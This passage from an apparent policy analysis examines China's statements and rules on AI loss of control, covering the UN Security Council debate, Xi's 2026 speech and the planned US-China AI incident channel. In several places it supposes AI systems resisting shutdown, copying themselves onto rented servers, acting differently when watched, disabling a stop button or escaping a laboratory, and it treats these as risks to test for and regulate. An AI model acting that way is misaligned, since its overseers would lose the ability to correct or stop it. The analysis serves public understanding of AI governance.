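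The same documents also support the opposite reading, that concern about loss of control remains advisory and ranks below growth and political security. In version 3.0, TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority". It also makes preventing risk the starting point of governance and gives development and security equal weight, so an official could cite the passage to support almost any decision. Sheehan and Singer point out that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, and conclude that China weighs opportunities more heavily than risks. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that academic debates on AI governance seemed to have little influence on policy.

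The breadth of the official list also supports this reading. OhmyNews notes that version 3.0 covers threats to ideological security and classes foreign export controls that interrupt China's supply chain as an inherent safety risk of AI. Chip shortages can seriously harm companies, but if anything they make an uncontrollable superintelligence less likely. Because the framework covers both supply disruptions and loss of control, an official can report a new chip factory as progress on "AI safety".

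Both readings are partly right because they concern different kinds of AI. The government has begun to regulate loss of control over agents, which can already damage companies and public services. Superintelligence is still discussed in prefaces, principles and scientists' speeches rather than regulated. The Standard similarly describes Chinese policymakers as treating AI as a powerful technology that they can govern with standards and state oversight. That confidence is reasonable for agents that people can still switch off, but Zeng's statement to the panel is a reason to doubt it for superintelligence.

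The mandatory standard for agents could narrow the gap between the two. Its drafters could require tests of whether an agent resists shutdown, copies itself or behaves differently when it detects that people are watching. They could instead limit the standard to data leaks and faulty transactions, which are easier to measure and more familiar to the companies that must comply.

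## What China has told other governments about controlling AI

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI. China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, spoke for the state. Britain, which held the Council's presidency, had invited Zeng Yi as an expert, along with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. Zeng warned that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe, and he repeated the warning to a panel in April 2026. He described his remarks to the Council as his personal view, so they didn't commit China to anything.

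### Two speeches at the Security Council

The table compares the speeches as they appear in the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

| Subject | Zeng | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Human extinction, from near-term or long-term AI | "Risks beyond human control" and "autonomous machine killing" |
| Superintelligence | People have given it no "practical reasons why it should protect humankind" | No mention |
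| Safeguards | Human control of weapons now; a long-term solution may take decades to find | Testing, warning systems and a "pause button at critical moments" |
| Next step | A Security Council working group on near-term and long-term problems | Guiding principles, with the UN coordinating and developing countries taking full part |

Zeng's first reason for fearing extinction was that AI might exploit human weaknesses without knowing what death is. For example, software that negotiated between countries could amplify their distrust of each other. His second reason was that a superintelligence might understand people and still have no motive to protect them. He suggested that humans might need to change how they treat one another and other species, an idea he had put into the symbiosis principles that January.

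Zhang said the world must keep AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse", according to the Chinese mission's English version of his speech, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*. The UN record translates the control he said people should have as a "pause button", while MIRI quotes the mission's version as "stop button". A developer could satisfy the UN wording by suspending a system for an hour.

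Either button would help with a system that people can still reach. But a superintelligence with no reason to protect humans would have no obvious reason to leave the button working, so Zeng's long-term worry undermines Zhang's main safeguard. In his speech, Zhang also demanded that leading technology companies avoid developing or using risky technologies that might have serious negative consequences. This goes further than a button because it could rule out building an uncontrollable system, but he didn't say who would decide which technologies were too risky.

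Other speakers were more explicit than Zhang about long-term risks. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister wanted governments to negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, pointed out that AI's own creators had warned of such risks.

China and the United States also criticised each other at the meeting. The American representative warned against using AI to censor or repress people, according to the South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*. Zhang accused "certain developed countries" of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technology, a complaint China repeated in many of its later statements on controlling AI.

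### From the position paper to the action plan

China had already set out its official view in a position paper on AI ethics. It submitted the paper on 16 November 2022 to a meeting of the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, according to *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2022). The position paper also covers civilian AI.

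Much of the Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) resembles the national governance committee's 2021 Norms, including the requirement that AI always stay under human control. The main difference is that the committee addressed people in China, whereas the position paper is about what all governments should require of their researchers. It also calls on governments to keep worst-case scenarios in mind and gradually build an early warning mechanism.

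Its most useful addition for the long term is that researchers should avoid the "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences. This implies that a technology can arrive before people are ready for it. However, the restriction covers only use, and a very capable system might cause harm while its developers are still training or testing it.

A week later, Zeng presented the paper to foreign readers in a China Daily article, *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (2022). He was promoting the state's position abroad as well as advising on policy at home, though the article isn't evidence that he drafted the paper.

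The Global AI Governance Initiative followed on 20 October 2023, three months after the Security Council meeting. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) begins by noting AI's "unpredictable risks" and says that governing AI "bears on the future of humanity". The Chinese government's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, as copied in the AGORA database, proposes testing and assessing AI according to levels of risk. Under such a system, software that runs a power grid would face stricter tests than software that sorts photographs. The Initiative also supports UN discussions on creating an international institution to govern AI. The UN General Assembly's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) records that Zhang sent the text to the secretary-general on 23 October and asked him to circulate it.

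Less than two weeks later, China joined the United States and other countries in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warns of potentially catastrophic harm, so China accepted stronger language in a shared text than it had used in its own position paper. The declaration also describes many AI risks as "inherently international" and calls for cooperation on them, but a government can agree with that without changing anything its companies do.

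A narrower agreement followed in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. This is much more specific than a general call for safety, because it is clear what would breach it. Outsiders would still struggle to detect a breach, since neither country is likely to let the other inspect its nuclear command system.

China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. MIRI quotes the plan's call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", and Premier Li Qiang asked there for a global framework as soon as possible. The plan therefore adds some urgency, but its opening, in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as an "international public good that benefits mankind". That description is a good reason to spread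 weather forecasting software as widely as possible, but it would be a poor guide to handling a model that might escape control, which governments would want as few people as possible to have.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi told the next World AI Conference that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The official English text, Xi's *Full text* (2026), doesn't define "loss of control" or mention AGI or superintelligence. Xi also asked "how to get along with thinking machines", and answered that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity". His question sounds close to Zeng's interest in coexistence, but Zeng expects that superintelligence will not be a tool.

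Xi named four kinds of measure to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control": laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning, and emergency response. If an AI agent began copying itself onto rented servers, monitoring might detect the copies, an early warning could alert the server companies, and an emergency team could shut the servers down. Officials could use the same system against a fraudster or a dissident. Xi did not specify a level of capability or risk at which a developer would have to stop, so the measures would mostly operate after a dangerous system existed.

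In the rest of the speech, Xi gave more weight to development. He put it first among his four main points, and all his specific promises concern it. Over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes, set up application centres with six regional and international groups, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather warning system. He gave no numbers, dates or responsible bodies for the measures on control. He also said that China's core "smart economy" industries were worth at least one trillion yuan. In 2017 the State Council set a similar target for the core AI industry by 2030, although the two categories may not be the same.

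Like Zhang, Xi compared AI to a horse, but he described a more obedient one. He wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability". The two are compatible up to a point, but Xi didn't say which should take priority if they conflict.

A separate action plan on the international governance of AI ethics came out on the same day. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that MIIT helped guide the plan and will work with international organisations to carry it out. The plan uses the UN's Pact for the Future and Global Digital Compact as its framework. Countries are to act "in light of their national conditions" on matters such as managing ethics throughout an AI system's life and sorting risks by type and level.

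MIIT also promised to protect women, children, older people and people with disabilities, and to encourage open-source tools for explaining AI, protecting privacy and reducing bias. Xinhua's account doesn't mention loss of control. The emphasis is on present harms, as in the domestic ethics measures that MIIT led. The reference to national conditions also lets each government choose how much to do.

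### The dialogue with the United States

Besides making statements to the UN, the Chinese government discusses AI directly with the United States, whose companies build the main rivals to Chinese models. In September 2026 the two governments held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it (United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026)). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)).

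The Americans call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's announcement uses only "artificial intelligence". President Donald Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to a Romanian report, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The name is therefore not evidence that the two governments are discussing machines that surpass people at everything.

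China and the United States may still discuss loss of control. Bessent listed autonomous agents that nobody can control among the possible topics, along with cyber and biological weapons reaching non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In a speech on 10 November, he said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

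The incident channel was still mostly an idea when the leaders announced it. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) pointed out that the White House gave no starting date and didn't say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is a weak commitment, because a general who approved an offensive would count as involved even if drones then chose every target on their own. No written statement from the talks includes the promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)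 relays Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That is broader but even less specific. Trump said both of them favoured at least minimal safeguards and admitted that they hadn't defined any.

By 21 November, the two governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and officials were preparing it as part of the trade talks.

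### Readiness to cooperate, or diplomacy

In July 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an advocacy group, compiled many of China's statements to show that China's leaders want to coordinate on AI. Its case rests largely on the consistency of these statements, in which an ambassador, the foreign ministry, a vice premier, the premier and the president all call for countries to work together. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious threat that people ignore. Chinese leaders also have a selfish reason to mean what they say, since an uncontrolled AI system could damage China as easily as any other country.

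Repeated public statements have some practical value even if they are insincere. A foreign negotiator can quote Xi to Chinese officials, who would find it awkward to argue that losing control of AI doesn't matter.

However, MIRI's selection makes the statements look more narrowly focused than they are. It begins with the State Council's 2017 plan, in which China aimed to lead the world in AI. It also quotes Xi's sentence on human control but omits the next one, in which he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", an objection to measures such as American limits on technology exports.

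That omitted sentence matters most to readers who see the statements mainly as diplomacy. Fortune (2026) featured it prominently in its report on the speech and explained that American-led restrictions had cut China off from some of the most advanced technologies. The 2022 position paper, Zhang's 2023 speech and the Initiative contain similar complaints about exclusive groups or obstruction. In these readers' view, appeals for joint safety help China present export controls as irresponsible and itself as a friend of developing countries. When a reporter asked whether dialogue with the United States would be enough for global governance, a foreign ministry spokesman answered that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). China has a veto in the Security Council, and in the General Assembly it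 can seek support from the countries to which it is offering training.

The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero sees similar motives in the Shenzhen summit. She told The Straits Times that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Friendly talks about AI safety would fit that aim whatever Xi believes about the risks. China can also call for global rules with little fear of soon having to obey them, because Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

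Diplomacy alone doesn't explain China's statements, because Chinese officials are also preparing mandatory safety requirements for AI agents at home. These will burden Chinese companies and win little credit abroad. A government can want American chips and also fear losing control of what it builds with them. China's speeches don't show what it would give up for safety.

### What China would do if it meant it

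The planned US-China AI incident channel is one of the best tests of China's statements to other governments about controlling AI. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and probably assign technical staff. Without reporting rules, the channel would be mainly symbolic. If China required companies to report serious incidents, including attempts by AI systems to escape human control, it would be preparing to use the channel.

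What China reported would matter even more. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Any government would readily complain about an attack on its own networks. Warning Washington that a model had escaped from a laboratory in Beijing would take much more commitment, especially if nobody abroad had noticed. It would embarrass a Chinese company and might encourage more American restrictions.

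Silence on the channel would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that there had been no serious incident or that officials feared revealing a weakness others could exploit. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend partly on how well it protects sensitive information.

Another test is whether China keeps talking when it has little to gain. On 16 November the United States further tightened China's access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, yet the AI dialogue remained scheduled. MIRI could take this as a sign that China values the talks for their own sake, but if Garcia Herrero is right, China would have kept the meeting anyway, hoping to prevent further restrictions. Stronger evidence would be China continuing the talks after getting the chips it wanted, or after losing hope of getting them.

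China could also accept limits on its own most capable models. For example, it could delay releasing a model that had resisted shutdown in tests, and share the test method with the Americans so that they could check their own models. A delay would be stronger evidence of good faith than an offer to exchange best practices, because a Chinese company would lose customers. A refusal to delay would be weaker evidence of bad faith, because China might sincerely want both countries to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone.

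The Shenzhen promise would be hardest to keep in military AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, which gives commanders a reason to accept a machine's recommendation without much thought. To make the promise meaningful, China and the United States would have to write down which decisions a person must make and allow enough time to make them. China might then have to give up some of the speed its military wants, without an easy way to check that the United States had done the same.
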